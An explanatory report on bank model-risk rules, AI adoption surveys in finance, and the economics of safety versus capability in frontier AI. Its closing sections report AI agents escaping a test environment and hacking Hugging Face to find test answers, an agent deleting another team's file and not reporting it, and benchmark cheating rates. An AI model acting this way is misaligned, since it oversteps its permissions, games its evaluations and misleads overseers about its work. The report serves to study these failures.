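|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and most rule-based software are out |
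| Which banks | All, with lighter procedures for simpler banks | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with exceptions | Usual, with an exception for urgent business needs |
| Review after launch | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Failure to comply | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

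The law firm Orrick says the old guidance led to substantial spending on compliance, especially on regular validation and documentation. Orrick advises banks, so it has reason to stress the burden, but the regulators themselves cited industry feedback as one reason for changing the guidance.

The guidance still covers the decision-tree credit model because it is complex, rests on statistical theory, and is neither generative nor agentic (an agentic system takes actions by itself, such as sending a payment). But validation should be easier. Where theory is of little help, validators may now use explanation methods or comparisons with other models, which suits machine learning better than the old emphasis on published research. The validation queue also gets shorter if the bank stops re-testing trivial models every year.

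Under the new text, good validation also depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. Orrick interprets this as a move away from independence. Reviewers should still have "sufficient independence", however, so the guidance offers little support for letting developers approve their own work. A small bank might now reasonably have a knowledgeable colleague of the developers do the review instead of hiring a consultant. That would be cheaper and perhaps quicker, but the reviewer would have to criticise people he works with.

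It is uncertain how much banks will change their practices. The large banks already have validation departments, and an international bank may keep the stricter procedures because SS1/23 still applies to its British business and one set is simpler than two.

### Did leaving out generative AI free the banks?

In principle, the exclusion of generative and agentic AI lets a bank design its own checks. A chatbot that answers staff questions doesn't need a validation meant for a lending model, and the bank can choose to test it for a week and then switch it on.

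Many banks were already treating AI systems separately from other models. In ProSight's survey, conducted before the change, 59 per cent of respondents said that their bank recorded AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Different banks may have answered in the two years, but the increase is very large. Of all respondents, 42 per cent said that their bank never validated the systems in a separate AI inventory. Full model validation was probably not delaying those systems, so the exclusion may have changed very little for these banks.

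Instead, banks mostly have a person check the output, as 71 per cent of ProSight's respondents reported. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, which draws on the Risk.net study, found that only one in five banks used tools to monitor whether this works. An employee who approves 300 AI-written answers a day may soon stop reading them closely. A third of the banks in the same study kept no logs for their generative models. These gaps suggest that banks were adopting generative AI faster than they were learning to control it, at least for modest internal uses.

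Critics of the exclusion argue that it gave banks less help without reducing their responsibility. Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) pointed out that banks still had to manage the risks. A cautious risk officer could take that as a reason to wait for clearer instructions. The agencies had promised a public request for information about AI as a step towards such instructions, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

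Meanwhile, regulators kept questioning banks about AI. Routine inspections began to cover AI in June, including banks' AI vendors and "kill switches" for turning a system off (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said three top regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

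A bank that has to answer such questions will want to have documents ready, whether or not any guidance requires them. Compliance costs can therefore return, with banks less certain than before about what would be enough. The questions may also have helped banks that had not thought about how to turn an agent off.

The OCC published its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. The title is misleading because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The OCC defines its term in a footnote as the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term would cover an ordinary chatbot on a bank's website. The new label follows an executive order from the same autumn.

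The framework has sixteen components and deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. For a payments agent, a bank might write down before launch what the agent may do, which accounts it may touch and when a person has to step in. The framework distinguishes between a person approving each action beforehand and a person watching who can intervene. Only watching is practical if the agent makes 10,000 small payments an hour. Validation can be more flexible than for older models, for instance where a supplier keeps updating the system.

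Nearly all of the OCC's framework describes things a bank "may" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks will surely read it anyway, because it shows them what an examiner is likely to ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) recommends it to clients for roughly that reason. The framework could become binding in practice, as SR 11-7 did, though the OCC has tried harder this time to prevent that.

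Neither the surveys nor the regulators have measured whether the exclusion changed how much generative AI banks use. ProSight ran its survey too early, Risk.net's questions about the rewrite covered only banks' opinions of it and what they expected from supervisors, and the OCC framework was only a month old in early December. A rise in use during 2026 would not show that the exclusion caused it, because the models also became much more capable that year. The most informative test would compare the time from proposal to launch for generative tools and for other machine-learning models at the same bank, before and after April.

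A bank that considers itself free of the model guidance must still follow the law on credit refusals. Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but may make an outcome harder to explain. If a generative system helped to reject a loan, the bank could ask it for the reasons, but its fluent answer might not describe what produced the decision. For lending, the exclusion therefore removed the general guidance on testing but left in place the duty to explain refusals, which is the hardest duty to meet with generative AI.

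## Do regulated financial firms adopt AI later than other firms?

Financial firms appear to use AI at least as much as other firms, which suggests that safety requirements don't strongly hold back adoption. According to the UK government's adoption plan, an official survey of British businesses in early 2025 found that 21 per cent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16 per cent across the whole economy. But the lead is small, and financial firms have other reasons to adopt early. They also use AI mostly for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

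### Finance against the rest of the economy

The 21 per cent figure combines banks with estate agents, who face few of the requirements that banks do. If estate agents took up AI quickly and banks slowly, the combined figure would not show the difference. The lead could also be partly due to chance. If 200 of the firms interviewed were in this group, the margin of error would be 5 or 6 points either way, which is as large as the lead.

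The government repeated the survey between January and April 2026, through 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that AI use had doubled to 32 per cent of firms and stood at 45 per cent in real estate. If the 45 per cent again includes finance, the group's lead has grown from 5 percentage points to 13. The figure may instead cover only property firms, in which case it does not show how many banks use AI.

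### Why one survey finds 75 per cent and another 21

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 financial firms about AI a few months before the government's first survey. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports that 75 per cent of the firms were already using it.

The two surveys covered very different firms. The government's survey used a representative sample of businesses, in which most firms are small and a two-person mortgage broker counts as much as a high-street bank. The regulators' 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. In the government's survey, larger firms adopted AI at over double the rate of smaller ones.

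However, size can't explain the whole gap. If large financial firms adopted AI at two and a half times their sector's average, a survey of large firms alone would find about 53 per cent using it, which leaves 22 points that size doesn't explain.

Part of the explanation may be that people count different things as AI. The regulators defined it broadly, as computer systems that do tasks that once needed human intelligence. Nearly a third of the uses that firms reported were "gradient boosting" models, which resemble the decision-tree credit model described earlier. A lender that has scored loans this way for ten years uses AI by that definition, but a broker answering a telephone survey may think only of chatbots.

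*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes the regulators' 2026 survey as voluntary and open to every firm. Firms that use AI are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Firms that had nothing to report, or that preferred not to discuss their AI with their supervisor, had little reason to take part.

Surveys of business in general differ just as widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 per cent of firms were using AI, more than double the British government's figure for 2026. Some of the difference may come from the other three countries, but the choice of respondents and questions probably matters more. In its adoption plan, the government compares the regulators' figure of 75 per cent with the average for the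 economy and concludes that finance is well ahead. This exaggerates the lead, because the two figures come from different methods that would give different results even for the same industry.

### Banks and fintechs

Comparing banks with fintechs avoids some of these problems, since both sell financial services and can answer the same questions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. It classes adoption as "advanced" if a firm has moved beyond pilots to at least extending AI across its business.

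| | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced adoption of AI | 47% | 30% |
| AI has transformed the business | 19% | 6% |
| Using or piloting agentic AI | 57% | 45% |
| AI for customer support, at least as a pilot | 82% | 67% |
| Higher profits from AI | 56% | 34% |
| Data quality or availability is an obstacle | 34% | 49% |

Fintechs are clearly ahead of banks. They often face lighter requirements, but they are also younger, which could explain the difference. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms across the economy, including in industries that have no equivalent of bank supervision. A bank may keep its customer records in several systems from the 1980s that don't work together, a problem it would have even without a regulator. The obstacles row in the table fits this explanation, as does the Cambridge researchers' view that the two groups differ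 mainly in investment and staff preparation.

The definition of a fintech also makes the comparison less fair to banks, because a firm that exists to sell financial services through new software will tend to adopt new software. If a bank sets up a digital lender as a separate company, the lender's adoption may count towards fintechs rather than banks.

Firms in poorer countries reported more advanced use of AI than firms in rich ones. Lighter supervision could be one reason. Another could be that the sample from poorer countries includes more fintechs, which have fewer old systems to replace. The survey covered only 352 financial firms across 151 jurisdictions, fewer than three per jurisdiction on average, so it cannot show how adoption varies with national rules.

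### Many uses, few important ones

A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to summarise meetings or to approve mortgages. In the regulators' 2024 survey, firms rated 62 per cent of their AI uses as low in importance, 22 per cent as medium and 16 per cent as high. Importance meant the effect on the firm's decisions and finances, including the number of customers affected. Only 2 per cent of uses involved fully automated decisions. The typical respondent had 9 uses, compared with 39 at the typical large UK bank and 49 at the typical large international bank.

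Those figures predate most of the growth in generative AI. The regulators published a new survey in October 2026 with 196 respondents, 105 of whom answered the full set of questions. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) and *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) report the main results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
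| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that firms rate as highly important | 16% | About 7% |
| AI systems in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Highly important systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warn against direct comparison, because different firms answered and the scope changed. Even so, the fall in the share of important systems is large. The number of important systems rose, so firms were still adding AI to important work, but they were adding it faster to low-stakes work. For example, if a bank goes from 16 important systems out of 100 to 21 out of 300, the share drops from 16 to 7 per cent.

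The same pattern holds for AI agents. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but mostly to support human decisions. Agents could act within preset rules at 46 per cent of firms, and needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22 per cent. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had given an agent broad freedom to act. This figure isn't comparable with the 2 per cent in the 2024 survey, which was a share of uses rather than firms. No more than 9 per cent expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year.

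Regulation may explain some of this caution, but firms outside bank supervision are cautious too. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, and neither do Citadel and Bridgewater. Citadel and Bridgewater are best known for their hedge funds, which the American guidance on bank models never covered. Hedge funds have other rules to follow, but the risk of losing a lot of money quickly would be reason enough for caution.

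AI use is shallow outside finance too. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

### What firms say holds them back

The regulators' 2024 survey asked firms how much different factors constrained their use of AI. The table shows the highest-ranked constraints and the share of firms that called each one large, medium or small. The Consumer Duty is an FCA rule requiring firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

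| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regulatory* | | | | |
| Data protection and privacy | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience and cyber security rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |
| *Non-regulatory* | | | | |
| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Shortage of skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
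| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

According to the news service FIN, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority told ministers that firms in the 2022 survey saw no particular regulatory barriers to safe AI adoption. By 2024, about half of firms or more named each of the three regulatory constraints, so either firms' views had changed or the regulators' summary had understated their concerns.

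The top regulatory constraint on the list was data protection law, which is a general law rather than a financial safety requirement. Banks hold more sensitive data than many other businesses, so the law affects them more, but relaxing financial regulation would not change it. Rules specific to finance ranked lower. Only one firm in twenty called the Consumer Duty and other conduct rules a large constraint, though 23 per cent complained that the Duty was burdensome and 13 per cent that it was unclear.

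More firms named the safety and robustness of the models as an obstacle to adopting AI than named any regulation, which bears on what firms would do without regulation. If a bank would refuse to launch an unstable lending model anyway, a rule requiring a stability test adds some paperwork but hardly any delay. Abolishing the rule would not get the model into use, because the bank would still wait until the model was stable. A requirement slows adoption only where it goes beyond what the firm would have chosen for itself.

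These firms seem to worry about failures at least as much as about compliance costs, so more reliable models would probably speed up adoption under the existing rules. The rules don't necessarily make models reliable, since some requirements may produce only documents.

Regulatory and non-regulatory constraints also overlap more than the table shows. A bank may worry about robustness because its supervisor will ask about it, or lack skilled staff because it needs so many of them for validation. And because the firms were answering their own regulators, they may have been more willing to blame the technology than the rules. Among the constraints that firms call *large*, data protection ranks slightly above robustness, and the shortage of skills ranks above both.

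In the 2026 survey, 40 per cent of respondents said concerns about information security and operational resilience were a major constraint on AI bought from outside suppliers, and 34 per cent said the same of limited insight into the supplier's system. Only 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77 per cent for the AI they built, and 81 per cent relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier. A safety requirement does seem to add to the difficulty here, as 54 per cent had trouble applying model risk principles to suppliers' models. But a bank that cannot see how a system works has a reason to hesitate over it even if no rule requires the bank to validate it.

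In the international Cambridge survey, 69 per cent of financial firms ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority. The British firms at the Bank of England's roundtables were less keen on more detailed guidance, perhaps because they already had SS1/23, the UK's model risk management principles for banks.

### Would finance have adopted faster without the rules?

Finance has large firms, plenty of money and decades of digital customer records. Any industry with those advantages should adopt AI early, so regulation could be slowing finance considerably even if it adopts AI slightly earlier than other industries.

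Differences in firm size alone could produce nearly the whole gap in the 2025 survey. Suppose that 35 per cent of large firms and 14 per cent of small ones use AI in every industry, and that large firms make up 30 per cent of finance and 10 per cent of other industries. Adoption would then be about 20 per cent in finance and 16 per cent elsewhere. Something could also be holding back adoption in finance even though it is higher than elsewhere. If finance's data and money would otherwise have raised its adoption to 30 per cent, the 21 per cent in the survey would mean that something had lowered it by 9 points.

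The official figures for 2025 are raw averages, so we can't use them to distinguish between these possibilities. A fairer test would compare insurers with companies of the same size in other industries, such as telephone companies, which also have millions of customers and long records of their behaviour. Another test could use a size threshold, like the $30 billion one in the American model guidance.

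Regulation also creates some of the adoption that these surveys count. Banks have to look for money laundering and report to their regulators, and AI can do part of that work. In 2024, firms ranked anti-money-laundering and fraud work among the areas where AI was already most useful, and a further 32 per cent expected to start using it for compliance and reporting within three years. A bank that buys AI software because the law requires it to screen payments has still adopted AI, but a telephone company has no such reason to buy it. Finance's lead may therefore come partly from its rules, apart from any effect they have on customers' trust.

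Comparing tasks within financial firms avoids the problem that industries differ in size, money and data. If requirements slow AI adoption, firms should use AI less for the tasks those requirements cover most closely. In the Cambridge survey, 79 per cent of financial firms were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes and 75 per cent to write software, compared with 57 per cent to detect fraud and 54 per cent to model credit risk.

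The gap of about 20 to 25 points is consistent with the theory that safety requirements slow adoption, but it probably overstates their effect. Many fintechs don't lend, so they have no credit risk to model. Lending mistakes also do more damage than mistakes in sorting email, so firms would adopt AI more slowly for lending even without regulation. Even if the requirements slow adoption, they have not kept AI out of credit, which is among the most closely regulated parts of banking. More than half of the firms surveyed, including some that may never make a loan, were at least trying AI for it.

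## What does it mean to say that safety and capability are complements in frontier AI?

Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Some AI companies say that safety and capability support each other in this way. If worries about safety limit how much financial firms use AI, for example, a developer with safer models might sell more of them. Critics reply that safety work takes researchers, computing power and time away from making models more capable. Both can be right, because safety can make capability more valuable even if the two compete for the same resources.

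### Complements and substitutes

Let V(s, c) be the value of an AI model with safety s and capability c. Safety and capability are complements if

∂²V/∂s∂c > 0

which means that a little more safety adds more value to a capable model than to a weak one. If this cross-partial derivative is negative, they are substitutes. If it is zero, the value of extra safety does not depend on capability. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so if capability makes safety more valuable, safety also makes capability more valuable.

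The table shows what customers might pay each year, in millions of dollars, for an AI agent that does bookkeeping.

| | Low safety | High safety | Extra value of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| High capability | 15 | 25 | 10 |

The weak agent only drafts entries for a person to check, so making it safer adds only 2 to its value. The capable agent could pay bills by itself if customers could rely on it, so making it safer adds 10. The difference, 10 − 2 = 8, is positive, so safety and capability are complements. Now suppose the capable agent seldom makes mistakes even without extra safeguards, and high safety raises its value only from 15 to 16. The difference becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so safety and capability are substitutes, although customers still prefer the safer agent.

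Safety can complement capability and still cost a company more than it earns. If high safety costs 12, the company loses money on it even in the first version of the example. The result also depends on whose value V measures. A company counts what its customers pay and leaves out harm to third parties, so safety may be worth much more to the public than to the company.

### Four claims that people run together

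The usefulness claim is that safety methods make a model better at its job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that it is "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately. But his example was that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, which shows capability helping safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

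Some early evidence supports the usefulness claim. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered small models' test scores but maintained or raised large models' scores. This is roughly what one would expect if safety and capability were complements, though those models were far weaker than today's. The claim would be wrong if similar training made the strongest current models worse at customers' tasks.

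The trust claim is that buyers use more of what they trust. Amodei says that Anthropic set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces push its rivals to copy them.

Most of Amodei's evidence concerns staff. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, but that something similar happens only sometimes with customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters.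 The trust claim would fail if customers ignored published differences in safety between models of similar price and ability.

According to the permission claim, safeguards keep governments and the public willing to let a developer operate. Amodei wants US law to make this partly true. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he proposes letting the government block the release or internal training of models "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public". Without such a law, the claim depends on whether careless developers face more restrictions in practice than careful ones.

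One incident in 2026 counts against a strong version of the permission claim. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI still had two new models on the market by November. A more harmful incident might have had a different result.

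Finally, the disaster claim is that avoiding a catastrophe keeps development going. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever makes a similar argument in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. He writes that people can have AI's benefits and still control the dangers if they prepare "the tools to pace the frontier" before they need them.

If p(s) is the chance that no disaster stops development at safety level s, and R(c) is the value of continuing at capability level c, the expected value is p(s) × R(c). Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 5 to the expected value if continuing is worth 100, and 50 if it is worth 1,000. Safety and capability are complements in this formula because people would lose more in a disaster when the technology is more capable, which makes added safety worth more.

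But each company receives only part of that benefit. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that closes all five, and continuing is worth 1,000 to each. A company that halves its own risk raises the chance that they all survive by about 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 9 to that company and 46 to the five together. If the precaution costs 20, it is worthwhile for the group, but no company will take it alone.

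The disaster claim would be wrong if investment and use kept growing after a major accident. The Hugging Face attack was too small to test this, since Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Competition for staff, computing power and time

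The opposing view is that a developer has to choose between safety and capability. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes "a brisk trade-off with safety research" when companies scale up their models quickly. The companies have less time to study their smaller models, and the large training runs use researchers and computers that safety projects also need. The researchers don't expect even safety-minded companies to strike the right balance while competing so hard.

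Safety and capability can compete for resources even if they are complements. Suppose a company has ten research teams, and the value of its model is s × c, where s is the number of teams working on safety and c the number working on capability. The cross-partial derivative is 1, so the two are complements, but every team that moves to safety leaves capability. With two teams on safety and eight on capability, the model is worth 16. Moving one team to safety raises its value to 3 × 7 = 21, and an even split raises it to 25. Moving more teams to safety after that lowers the model's value.

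Competition may push the company away from the even split. If buyers all choose the most capable model, a company with five teams on capability loses every sale to a rival with six. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If a company with a two-month lead waits six weeks while its rivals continue, its lead shrinks to less than three weeks.

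Amodei accepts that the leading company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices but also accelerates the field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first doesn't justify the second, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

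### A game between users, developers and regulators

According to the trust claim, demand for safe products will reward safe developers. Alalawi and colleagues examined when this works, using a game in which one user, one developer and one regulator meet in each round. The user decides whether to use an AI system, the developer whether to pay extra to make it safe, and the regulator whether to pay to enforce the rules. Players tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better, so profitable behaviour spreads without anybody working out the best strategy.

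The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts the system. They come from values the researchers used in their simulations, including a case in which unsafe AI harms the user half as much as safe AI helps.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
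| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

If a user doesn't adopt the system, the user gets a payoff of zero, and the developer and regulator receive no income but still pay for any safety work or enforcement.

In this basic version, a regulator always does better by not enforcing. Developers then do better by building unsafe systems, and users stop using AI because they lose 2 each time. A larger fine doesn't help, because no regulator imposes it. If unsafe AI still benefited users slightly, they would keep using it.

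Suppose the government pays regulators a reward for catching unsafe developers, worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing them. If everybody uses AI, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers build safely, there are too few offenders to catch, and regulators stop enforcing. Developers then cut corners again, and the cycle repeats. In the simulations, this cycle appeared when half of users started out trusting AI, half of developers building safely and half of regulators enforcing. When only a tenth of each group started that way, use of AI died out.

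The result improves if users can see each regulator's record and use AI only when the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce them now gets a payoff of zero, while one that does gets 3.5 from overseeing a safe developer. Developers also prefer to be safe, because their payoff is 3.5 instead of 2.5. This works for the same reason that reliable information brings good cars back to a market full of lemons.

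Users' caution can increase AI adoption when enforcement is cheap, but it can reduce adoption when enforcement costs more than the regulator earns. When the researchers raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, regulators mostly gave up enforcing. Cautious users then did without AI, even where an unsafe system would have done them some good.

The game supports the trust claim only under these conditions, and it assumes complementarity instead of testing it. A safe system is worth 6 more to the user than an unsafe one (4 compared with −2). If a more capable system doubles both the benefit and the harm, safety is worth 12. But if an unsafe system gave users the full benefit minus a fixed loss, safety would be worth the same however capable the system was. Complementarity therefore depends on whether the damage a model can do grows with what it can do for its users, which seems likely for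 agents that act by themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. In the model, users can accept or reject AI but cannot choose between competing systems, so a safe developer never loses a customer to a more capable rival.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Many companies adapt another company's general-purpose AI model for a particular use, such as medicine or banking. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when safety rules apply to the model's maker, the firm that adapts it, or both. In the paper's economic model, the maker first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The adapter can then add to both, and the two firms share the revenue. A rule sets a minimum level of safety, and each firm either complies or abandons the product.

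Their basic example is easier to follow in points and dollars. Each point of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which the firms split equally, and adding p points costs a firm (p²/100) million dollars. Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the cost of safety, so the table covers safety alone.

| Rule | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Maker's gain | Adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
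| No rule | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| Adapter must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20m | $4m |
| Maker must reach 50 and adapter 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25m | $25m |

Without a rule, each firm stops at 25 points because another point would cost it more than the half-million dollars it would receive. Together they bring the product to 50. Setting a minimum of 40 for the adapter lowers total safety by a fifth. The maker knows that the adapter must bring the product to 40 even if the maker contributes nothing, so it adds nothing, saving $6.25 million in costs and losing only $5 million in revenue. Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 points has a similar effect in this example.

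When both firms face strong rules, safety doubles and each firm gains another $6.25 million. Each would like to promise more safety if the other did the same, but neither can trust the other's promise, because breaking it would be profitable. The rule works as a commitment device by making both promises binding.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in a large class of cases, some weak rule on the adapter will backfire. These include cases where safety work makes performance cheaper, has no effect on its cost, or makes it slightly more expensive. A badly placed rule can therefore harm the public even when safety and capability are complements. They also found examples of backfiring when the firms could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning the rule. A rule on the maker alone never backfired.

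Both firms gain from the strong rule because buyers in the model pay for safety, as in the trust claim. If safety brought in no revenue in the basic example, neither firm would add any safety, and a required minimum would only cost them money. The model also leaves out rival makers, harm to third parties, and the possibility that the adapter makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues note that, in practice, adapting an AI model can weaken the safeguards its maker built in.

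### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, because the company wanted better security for its models and better alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, as part of the change, more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance capability to projects that include alignment.

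Those transfers are direct evidence that safety and capability compete for staff. They don't show that the two are substitutes in value, because Anthropic may have been like the company with two safety teams and eight capability teams, which gained by moving one. The reasons for the delay mostly concern the disaster claim. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, though in September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons the industry should slow down.

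Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland, who reports the figure, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Both could be right, since six weeks may determine which company has the best model to sell without much changing when the industry develops a dangerous one.

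Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland projects that if this wait continued as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the forecasting model from Lifland's group and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that repeated short waits slow progress more than a single late training run.

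Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious commercial damage. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and it does not show whether customers prefer a more careful company.

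On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. That requirement would put the permission claim into practice.

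The proposal also suggests that OpenAI does not expect each company to benefit enough from safety to take adequate precautions without an agreement. This fits the example of the five companies, in which each receives only a fifth of the benefit of its own precautions.

An agreement of this kind needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results.

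### Cheating rates and useful work

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents do this, among other hazards, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The table shows some of the results from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

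| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results bear mainly on the usefulness claim, because an agent that cheats has not done what the customer wanted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5 per cent, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Stronger warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models sometimes cheated more when warned. A model that stops cheating may just fail openly, but the customer then knows the work still has to be done.

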